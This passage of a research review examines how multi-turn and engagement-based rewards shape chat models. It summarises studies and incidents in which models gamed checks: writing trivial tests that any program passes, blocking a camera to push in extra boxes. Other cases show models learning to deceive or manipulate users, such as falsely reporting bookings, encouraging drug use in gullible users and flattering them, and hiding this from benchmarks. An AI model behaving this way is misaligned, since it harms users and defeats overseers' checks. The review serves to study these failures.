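A one-turn reward can also teach models not to attempt an answer when a request is incomplete. *ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to remove one or two necessary conditions from maths problems. For an incomplete problem, a model earned a reward of 1 for asking a question, discussing the problem, hedging or refusing, and 0 for attempting an answer. For a complete problem, it earned 1 only for a correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 also classified the replies, and no simulated user answered the model's questions.

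On maths problems split over several turns, the scores were:

| Model | Before training | Standard reinforcement learning | ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.4 | 47.2 | 55.4 |

Wang and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning makes models overconfident and more likely to get lost in a conversation. Their models did attempt answers more often after standard training, but their multi-turn scores still rose by 9 and 12 points, which the researchers attribute to better maths. The improvement in maths therefore outweighed any harm from overconfidence.

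The paper reports that ICPO improves on standard reinforcement learning by an average of 75%, but that figure matches a comparison with the untrained models. The average improvement over standard reinforcement learning is about 22%.

ICPO also did better than several methods that keep a model's answers varied without singling out incomplete requests. On the 7B model, ICPO scored 55.4 and the best of these methods scored 51.6. Accuracy on ordinary maths tests was about the same with ICPO as with standard training.

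The reward works much like foresight approval. The designers decided in advance that holding back is useful when a condition is missing, and training rewards it regardless of what happens next. This supports the suggestion in the MONA work that better turn-level scores can supply foresight while the horizon stays short. But the rule is crude, because it rewards a flat refusal as much as a question about the missing condition. The software can also identify a problem as incomplete only because it removed something from it. In an ordinary chat, a rater would have to work out what is missing and whether it matters.

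### How much comes from the training data?

Some of the improvement in multi-turn chat may not require multi-turn examples at all. Graf and colleagues, whose synthetic conversations improved Olmo 3 7B without any later reward, repeated their training with each added conversation cut to a single turn. The win rates against the model's own single-turn answers, in per cent, were:

| Training | No added data | Cut to one turn | Up to eight turns |
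|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating replies | 30.1 | 40.2 | 41.9 |
| DPO | 35.0 | 38.9 | 40.9 |

The one-turn examples produced 10.1 of the 11.8 points gained through imitation and 3.9 of the 5.9 points gained through DPO. Most of the benefit on this measure therefore came from adding more chat data, with replies largely from stronger models. The earlier turns mattered more in the comparison with GPT-4's answers to the single requests, where imitation raised the win rate from 10.0% to 16.9% with one-turn examples and to 20.7% with the full conversations.

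Graf and colleagues created these conversations in two ways. For some, GPT-4.1 wrote paraphrases of a real request, or questions related to it, to serve as earlier user messages. These messages did not respond to anything the assistant had written. For the others, a language model played the user and followed up on the assistant's replies. Training a model to imitate the new conversations lowered its score on a test of following precise instructions from 81.3 to 72.8. DPO largely avoided this drop.

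These results make it harder to attribute improvements to the reward horizon in experiments that also add new conversations. A model trained on simulated chats may improve because of the extra examples, the conversation histories or the later reward. A fair comparison would train both models on the same examples and change only how much of the later conversation the reward covers.

### The same replies with different labels

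Zhang and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions is the closest to such a test, besides CollabLLM's comparison of windows. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which had first learned to ask questions by imitation. Each model wrote six clarifying questions for an ambiguous or ordinary search query. The researchers then used DPO to train the models on pairs of these questions, changing only the labels between versions.

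One version took its labels from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. Another simulated the next turn. Each query had a set of accepted answers, each standing for a user who meant something different by the query. A simulated user with one of these meanings in mind replied to the clarifying question, and a model then answered the original query. The question that led to the expected answer for more users was labeled as better.

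The results below are F1 scores, which combine how many of the accepted answers the model found with how many of its own answers were right:

| Model | Imitation only | Single-turn labels | Labels from the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Models trained on labels based on the next turn scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than models trained on single-turn labels. The single-turn labels helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models. Both kinds of training used the same replies and algorithm, so neither extra conversations nor a different training method can explain the gap.

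The two kinds of label were based on different information, though. The simulation checked its results against the accepted answers, while Starling was given only the query and the clarifying questions. In SWEET-RL, a critic scored individual turns much better when it had access to a reference solution, so access to the accepted answers may account for part of the gain here too.

All the models in this comparison asked a question every time, so the table shows only that they learned to ask better questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate version, based on Llama 2, that could either ask or answer. It answered directly 44% of the time and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the choice was made at random at the same rate. Looking a turn ahead improved these models' questions much more than their decisions about when to ask.

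## Training experiments: what models learn when reward depends on later turns or on users' ratings

When reward depends on later turns, a model gets credit for asking a clarifying question that improves its next answer. It can also raise its later reward by making the checks on its later work easier to pass. Farquhar and colleagues built three small tasks where this is possible. In each task, they trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA, which optimizes one step at a time and relies on an overseer's approval to account for later consequences.

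### Tests that any program could pass

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a simple Python problem and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then writes the program. A separate copy of Gemini grades the tests from 0 to 1 on whether the inputs are valid and the outputs correct, but ignores how much of the problem they cover. The program's grade is the share of the model's own tests it passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. The tests' grade counts a tenth as much as the program's. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, to leave room for improvement in training.

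Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The transcripts show the model writing tests that a wrong program could pass. After about 500 training steps, one problem asked for a program that sorts a list. The model wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. The repeated test was correct, so the grader's check of the tests did not lower the reward. Leaving out the sorting function also saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to the reward. Later in training, the model's programs returned a constant.

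MONA's agents received the same grades and also found such tricks by chance during training. But an easy test earned no more reward than a demanding one when the model wrote it, so training did not reinforce writing easy tests. On a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of words, the MONA agent tested phrases of several words, single letters and a string of spaces, while the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string.

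The two methods differ only in horizon, so this experiment is better evidence about the horizon than experiments in which the data or the rater's knowledge also changed. But the researchers designed the task to contain a two-step trick, so it cannot show how often ordinary tasks contain one. MONA also does not prevent a one-step trick, in which the model writes a program that checks for each test's input and returns the expected output. Only better grading would discourage that.

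### Varying the horizon in a small grid

Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon more finely in a toy world of 16 squares, where an agent pushes boxes into a hole in the corner. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But an agent that first slides a box in front of the camera can go on to push in both. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra steps can never lose the agent more than 0.5, while the second box earns it 1. Blocking the camera therefore earns more reward over the whole episode, provided the agent has time to push in both boxes.

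The researchers calculated the approval from how well an ideal agent, which stops after one box, would do from each position. They then added random errors to imitate a fallible overseer.

With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box, as intended. As the horizon grew, agents blocked the camera from more starting positions. With noisy approval, short-horizon agents were less reliable, and agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even at high noise, though, some horizon still let agents perform well without blocking the camera. With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but they blocked the camera less than agents with very noisy approval.

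The range of safe horizons also depends on how many steps the trick takes. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes were needed to block the camera. When more were needed, the horizon could be longer before agents learned to block it. A developer who knew the length of the shortest trick could therefore set the horizon just below that length, but nobody knows it for a conversation, where praise at turn two might raise the reward at turn three or at turn thirty.

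In another run, the agent began training with a habit of blocking the camera every time. MONA removed this habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch, so the short horizon helped remove the trick as well as keep the agent from discovering it. This is mildly reassuring about habits that a chat model brings from earlier training, but the approval in this run was accurate and favoured the intended behaviour. Training would not discourage a habit in the same way if the overseer liked it or did not notice it.

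Training with a longer horizon does not always produce the undesired behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which two agents could do better over a series of auctions by taking turns to win at low prices. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to find this arrangement. The agents tried coordinating in various ways and their rewards briefly jumped, but they went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the training set-up and treat the result as inconclusive.

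### Approval from a simulated ending

In the third task, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made loan decisions that depended on the applicant's nationality, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality.

In this task, the agent first summarises an application and then decides from the summary alone. A follow-up experiment, which is directly relevant to chat training, added a frozen model (one whose parameters don't change during training) that also made a decision from each summary. The reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The agent's horizon was still one step, but nationality again influenced the decisions.

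The reward for decisions was flawed because it measured agreement with records that favoured one nationality. Under MONA's usual approval, a summary gets no credit for the decision that follows, so the flaw doesn't affect how the agent writes summaries. Approval from the frozen model restores that credit. Freezing the model stops the agent from learning to coordinate its summaries with its own later decisions, but the frozen model still responds to summaries in predictable ways that training can exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning also seems to have begun by exploiting such responses. Its early summaries worked on a frozen decision-maker, and its success depended more on the agent's own decisions only later in training.

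Several methods that improve multi-turn chat depend on simulated continuations of the conversation, including REFUEL, CollabLLM and the labels that Zhang and colleagues used for clarifying questions. These methods can therefore reinforce a reply that makes the conversation's ending look better than it is.

How much this matters depends on how the final score is computed. Zhang and colleagues check the final answer against a list written in advance, which a persuasive question cannot change. CollabLLM's coding reward includes a similar check, but it also includes a language model's rating for engagement, which the trained model might raise by being charming. REFUEL relies entirely on a reward model, so its training favors whatever that reward model overvalues in a whole conversation. A rise in the training score would not show the problem, just as the coding agent's reward did not show that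 its tests were useless.

Simulation removes some risks. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent gains nothing in a simulator from a trick that depends on features the simulator lacks. A short simulated continuation also gives the agent less room to carry out an elaborate plan. But if the simulated user is easy to flatter, the agent can still be rewarded for flattery after just one more turn.

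### Ratings from users who can be exploited

Models can learn serious manipulation without any later turns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the chat version of Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. They chose four settings in which a bad reply could please the user:

| Setting | Turns | Situation | What the model learned |
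|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 2 | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see the error | To report success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on an action | 2 | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful | To leave out the risks and nudge the user into it |
| Politics | 1 | The user's question reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

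The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except some about harmful actions. The bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one example, the trained model told a chef who had overdosed on heroin that taking some before an important evening was a great idea. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

Two of the settings last only one turn, and users in them liked the harmful reply as soon as they read it, so the short horizon offered no protection. These are the worst cases of the sycophancy that MONA cannot prevent.

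In the two-turn settings, the simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10, and Williams and colleagues averaged the ratings over the conversation. They labelled the top sixteenth of conversations good and the bottom sixteenth bad. Training then made every reply in a good conversation more likely and every reply in a bad one less likely. The second rating therefore affected how the first reply was trained, so these settings had a horizon of two turns.

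In the booking setting, the model probably didn't need reward from later turns to learn to report false successes, because the user cannot see the error message and is pleased immediately. In the advice setting, however, the simulated user decides after the first reply whether to take the harmful action, such as skipping a prescribed medicine. Users who take it have a good experience, which can raise their ratings of the model's next reply. Encouraging the harmful action can therefore be rewarded a turn later, and myopic training should not reward this kind of influence.

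The setting illustrates the safety argument but doesn't measure how much a short horizon would help. If users would also have rated the encouraging first reply highly, as they may have, myopic training would reinforce it too. Separating these effects would require a second version of the setting, where each reply kept its own rating. The researchers also acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead so reliably to good experiences.

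Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps in exploratory runs and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. The result is weak, but it does not support the view that rewarding a model over more turns automatically makes it more manipulative.

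### Finding the few who can be exploited

Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of the users willing to reward this. The model could see a short profile of each user, which described the exploitable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage harmful habits in these users and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

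In the version published in 2025, Williams and colleagues add that such targeting depends partly on how easily the model can identify exploitable users. They tested this in follow-up experiments where half the users were exploitable. An arbitrary trait in the profile, such as a favourite colour, was enough for the model to target them. When the two groups differed only subtly in their opening messages, the model struggled in one-turn conversations but had no trouble with two turns. When the openings were identical, the model had to rely on how users responded during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

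The second turn helped the model here by giving it more information about the user. Myopic training would not remove that advantage, because a model trained one reply at a time still reads the earlier conversation. It could learn to limit flattery at turn two to users whose response at turn one suggested they would like it.

Standard tests can miss behaviour this selective. On one sycophancy benchmark, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training in which 2% of users were exploitable. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training, the score fell to 0.06, but the model still encouraged harmful habits in the therapy setting. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about its success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

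When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason before replying, its reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user. A developer reading this reasoning would see apparent concern for the user, even though the model had learned the behaviour from ratings.

### Ratings given after the consequences

The users in these experiments rated replies before experiencing the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of collecting ratings afterwards. Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, simulates what the user does after the conversation and what happens as a result, then collects the rating.

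In the main experiment, a shopping assistant answers a customer's questions about three products. The assistant can see a table of their features and prices, but the customer cannot. Her true benefit is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that lacks what she needs. If she buys a suitable product, her benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

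Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the assistant falsely says that the cheapest one does, she buys it expecting a benefit of 1. If it tells the truth, she buys nothing and expects 0, so an immediate rating favours the lie. Once she finds out that the television lacks 8K, the lie is worth −1 and the truth is still worth 0, so a later rating favours honesty.

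Liang and colleagues express the difference through two values:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) is how well she will do if she acts on it when the facts are s. The first value takes the facts from her own beliefs, b(z), which the assistant can distort. The second takes them from a *world model*, P, which predicts outcomes without using the assistant's claims. The world model may sometimes be wrong, but the assistant cannot bias the errors in its own favor.

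The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B as both the simulated customer and the world model. When Llama 2 7B trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true benefit fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both, and true benefit became positive. Satisfaction and true benefit also diverged when a model trained on immediate ratings in two other settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses.

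Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people, who chose what to ask and received replies written in advance by one of the models. The people rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
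| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants equally until they saw what they had bought. This experiment provides some of the clearest evidence in the field that immediate ratings can reward a model for misleading people, and that ratings that take the outcome into account can correct this.

The training affected general sycophancy much less than it affected honesty about the products. On a benchmark measure where lower is better, the original Llama 3 8B scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667. Both versions had trained only on shopping conversations, so even this small transfer is notable.

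### The dispute over hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight deals with sycophancy, a single-step hack, but invites multi-step hacking. They cite the frozen-model result as an example. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with sycophancy by other means.

The disagreement depends on what the model can influence in the simulated future. In RLHS, the assistant cannot change the television's resolution, because the world model does not take the assistant's claims as input, but it can influence the simulated customer, who reads those claims and whose decision is part of the outcome. Her role is much like that of the frozen model in the loan task. If the final score has a flaw, the assistant can learn to steer her towards decisions that exploit it.

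There is little to exploit in the shop, because the product table determines whether the purchase was suitable. The simulated future also contains only a purchase and its result, so the assistant has no later replies to set up with an earlier one. The frozen-model experiment therefore points to a risk in more ambitious uses of hindsight, but does not show that the shopping assistant learned such exploits.

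Hindsight ratings are less reliable when the outcome is the person's own later satisfaction. Bob, who was converted by conspiracy videos, would still rate them +100 in hindsight. The formulas of Liang and colleagues hold the user's preferences fixed, so they account for false beliefs about a television but not for a change in what the user wants. Liang and colleagues note that their method may need to be more adaptive for multi-stage processes.

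Some of the benefit might also be available without simulating outcomes. A rater who could see the product table would immediately recognise the false claim about the resolution, so the horizon could remain one turn. This would satisfy MONA's rule against using outcomes, but it would not help where the relevant facts do not exist yet. For example, nobody can look up whether a café will cover its rent next year, so a rater has to predict it, simulate it or wait.

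The two groups are also thinking about different systems. Liang and colleagues want to correct a failure that current models show in a simple shop. Farquhar and colleagues are worried about far more capable systems, and did not recommend MONA for those of early 2025. A developer could, without contradiction, use hindsight for today's shopping assistants and give it up for agents whose plans people can no longer follow, though nobody knows at what point to switch.

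### Experiments from 2026

Recent work gives little reason to expect that a longer horizon will fix a bad reward. Baldo and colleagues thought multi-turn training might reduce reward hacking in their counselling model, because the model's habits would appear in the conversation history, where the reward model might penalise the repetition, and because the reward would be spread over several replies. Some of the same bad habits still returned.

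By the end of the single-turn run, more than 90% of replies contained at least one of the 20 habits on the researchers' list, and the average reply contained more than four. The score for how natural and unformulaic the replies were fell the most, from 3.29 at the model's best point to 2.52. In the parallel run on short stories, habits also appeared in the model's private reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

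These habits earn reward within the reply that contains them, so training reinforces them whether the horizon is short or long. The experiment provides less evidence about manipulation, because the simulated patient gave no ratings and the model could not earn reward directly by gaining the patient's approval.

Besides training assistants in multi-turn conversations with simulated users, Suh and colleagues trained one on single replies, using real conversations between people and chatbots as the history. Of the assistants trained with simulated users, only the one whose simulator had learned to imitate real users consistently matched or beat the one trained on single replies.

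The assistants in this comparison differed in both reward horizon and conversation histories, since the single-turn assistant had real histories and the others had mostly simulated ones. The result suggests that realistic conversations can help as much as a longer horizon. However, the test covered only the final reply to a given conversation, so it could not measure the benefit of asking a useful question earlier. It also did not check for manipulation.

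*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that reward hacking may become more pronounced over longer horizons, because a model can exploit a reward through a series of actions instead of one shortcut, but it leaves testing this to future work. Farquhar and colleagues' tasks remain the cleanest comparisons of horizons with the scores held fixed, but none involves a conversation with a person.

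Simulated users may be a poor substitute for that person. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real people's conversations with models to simulated versions of those conversations. The real people became only slightly more sycophantic over a conversation, and stayed less sycophantic than the models. Simulated users became highly sycophantic as soon as they had a reply to respond to, and grew more so until they surpassed the models.

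When real people talked with the model, sycophancy on one side tended to increase it on the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so at the next turn. Training with a longer horizon rewards a model for how its replies change the user's later behaviour, so a simulator that misrepresents how users react can hide a risk or create one that real users would not.

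## Evidence from chatbots in use

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT's default model, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The company blamed short-term feedback. The incident only partly fits the argument against turn-level reward.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o that were intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click after a reply.

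The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend it became clear that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

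OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. A thumbs-up is short-term feedback because the user clicks before she knows how the advice will turn out. As in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, this is a problem with the label, and it can arise however many turns the reward covers.

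OpenAI has not said that it changed the optimisation horizon in the April update. If the horizon stayed the same, it cannot explain why the new version was more sycophantic, though it may have contributed to the sycophancy of both versions.

In its longer account, OpenAI puts more emphasis on the balance between rewards. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' stored memories also made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI normally tests such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial alone. It could therefore probably measure how sycophantic the model becomes with only the thumbs-up signal added, but it has not published that comparison.

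### Users came back more often

Measuring success over a longer period would not necessarily have caught the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the flattering version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it.

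A user's return the next day is a more distant outcome than a click on a reply. If OpenAI had rewarded earlier replies for return visits, training would probably have pushed the model towards HH's behaviour. The A/B test may have been too short to show whether people would tire of the flattery, and many vocal users disliked it as soon as everyone had it. Return visits are also hard to interpret, because people may come back to a chatbot for its flattery or for its usefulness. OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company treats return visits as a sign of usefulness.

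OpenAI used return visits to choose between finished versions, and there is no evidence that it also trained on them. Krueger and colleagues warned that this kind of selection could favour long-range influence even when every training update is myopic. HH is a case of a company selecting partly on users' later behaviour, but nobody has shown that the model had learned to influence people over the long run, and users may have returned only because they enjoyed each reply.

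The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The reward signal added in April cannot have caused sycophancy in a model released in March, so at least part of the problem predated that signal.

The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

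### A chatbot that aimed for longer conversations

Developers of companion chatbots had already tried optimising for engagement directly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained a reward model on the app's logs to predict whether a user would keep talking:

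$$R(s_t,y_t)=P(\text{user sends at least } K \text{ more messages}\mid s_t,y_t)$$

The logs already recorded which conversations continued, so nobody had to rate anything. The chatbot was a GPT-J model with 6 billion parameters. The app used the scores to choose the best of N replies, usually four, and did not retrain the chatbot on them. Setting K to 2 worked better than 1, and higher values brought no further benefit.

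The system picks one reply at a time, but it is not myopic in the relevant sense, because the score predicts what the user will do later. It made conversations up to 70% longer. In a 30-day test on new users, Irvine and colleagues compared this reward model with one that predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking the chatbot to write another, and with one that predicted both. The changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model were:

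| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that predicted a user's immediate reaction raised retention about twice as much as the one that predicted further messages, although it barely lengthened conversations. So a signal that covers more turns is not always a better predictor of retention a month later. The experiment did not measure flattery or whether the extra conversation benefited users.

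### When people prefer replies that serve them worse

Return visits and longer chats would matter less if people soon came to dislike flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond to flattery in three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

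People who received the endorsement became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Willingness to repair fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the live conversations. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. When the advice came from an AI, they were also 13% more willing to return with similar questions.

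In the live experiment, people gave their ratings after the whole conversation, so a conversation-level reward based on those ratings would have favoured the sycophantic chatbot, as a thumbs-up on a single reply might.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral option, so some of the preference for endorsement may have been a dislike of criticism. They also asked people whether they would return instead of observing whether they did. An apology is not always the right response to a conflict, though the imagined disputes came from a forum where most people had judged the person to be in the wrong.

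*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. Over three weeks, people assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each about personal problems. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

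Over the three weeks, users consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and its advantage in making people feel understood grew. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

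OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction may therefore do little about sycophancy if that means satisfaction with the chatbot. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. A reward based on that rating would penalize flattery, but the signal is weak. Detecting a difference of this size (0.2 standard deviations) with 80% probability takes roughly 400 people per group, and tracing it back to particular replies would be far harder.

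The choice of long-range measure can also change the answer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied a related behaviour, in which a chatbot acts like a friend by expressing emotions or claiming to have had experiences. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to make it more or less friendly in this way, and 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks.

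In a month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, users rated friendlier versions of a chatbot 11 points more engaging than colder ones on a 100-point scale at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Users of the friendlier versions also felt sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and their sadness grew faster than that of other users. A developer who rewarded enjoyment would therefore give friendliness less credit after a month than after the first session, while one who rewarded attachment would give it more. The study found no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health.

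The experiments used chatbots that researchers had altered. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using automated tools. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which the chatbot could badly distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

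In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with at least a moderate risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind used in Anthropic-style training to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

Its developers had explicitly trained it for those qualities, so a reward model's stated aim does not guarantee that it avoids this problem. The feedback data have limits because users choose when to click, and a risky conversation may not end in harm. Some people may also sincerely want someone else to decide for them. But others later regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, and a click made before sending could not reflect that regret.

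### Safety in long conversations

OpenAI also acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI's later figures do not include the failure rate at each turn. As with SPINE's arguments, only that rate could show whether the risk rises. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports reliability above 95% on a set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It gives no earlier percentage for the same set, so the size of the improvement is unclear. OpenAI also warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent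 ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. These numbers are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Readers also can't compare them with October's 95%, because the tests may have been different.

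Part of OpenAI's remedy was to give ChatGPT information from earlier chats. A separate model writes short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult in a later chat. With these notes, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, though OpenAI again did not give the starting rates. A request that looks harmless in a new chat may be alarming in light of the previous one, and changing the reward horizon would not help a model that cannot see that earlier chat when it replies.

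### The same models on short and long tests

Anthropic published more informative figures in December 2025, with results for several models on the same tests. One test used single messages about suicide or self-harm, and another used whole conversations. A third gave the model a real conversation in which an older Claude model had replied, sometimes badly, and asked it to continue as if the earlier replies were its own. The percentages of appropriate responses were:

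| Model | Single message, clear risk | Multi-turn conversation | Continuing an old chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

Opus 4.1 scores 41 percentage points lower in longer conversations than on single messages, but the two tests apply different standards. The single-message scores cover requests where the danger is obvious. In the longer conversations, the danger varies, and the model must also ask useful questions and offer help without being overbearing, so it could fail for reasons unrelated to length. To isolate the effect of length, Anthropic would have to place the same final message after histories of different lengths and grade the responses by the same standard.

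Comparisons down each column are safer. The older Opus was close to perfect on single messages, but its successor scored 30 points higher than it did on whole conversations. A developer who tested only single messages would have missed how much room there was for improvement and nearly all of the improvement itself.

Continuing an old chat involves a kind of covariate shift, but Opus 4.5 did slightly better at this than on the ordinary multi-turn test, so an unfamiliar history does not always hurt performance. It did much worse on a similar test of sycophancy, where it changed course appropriately in only 10% of old chats. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these chats for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

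Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushing back against users. Testers sometimes found this pushback excessive, and Anthropic had reduced it in Opus 4.5. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the difference came from what the training rewarded and is not evidence that Haiku had a longer horizon.

### Pushback from real users

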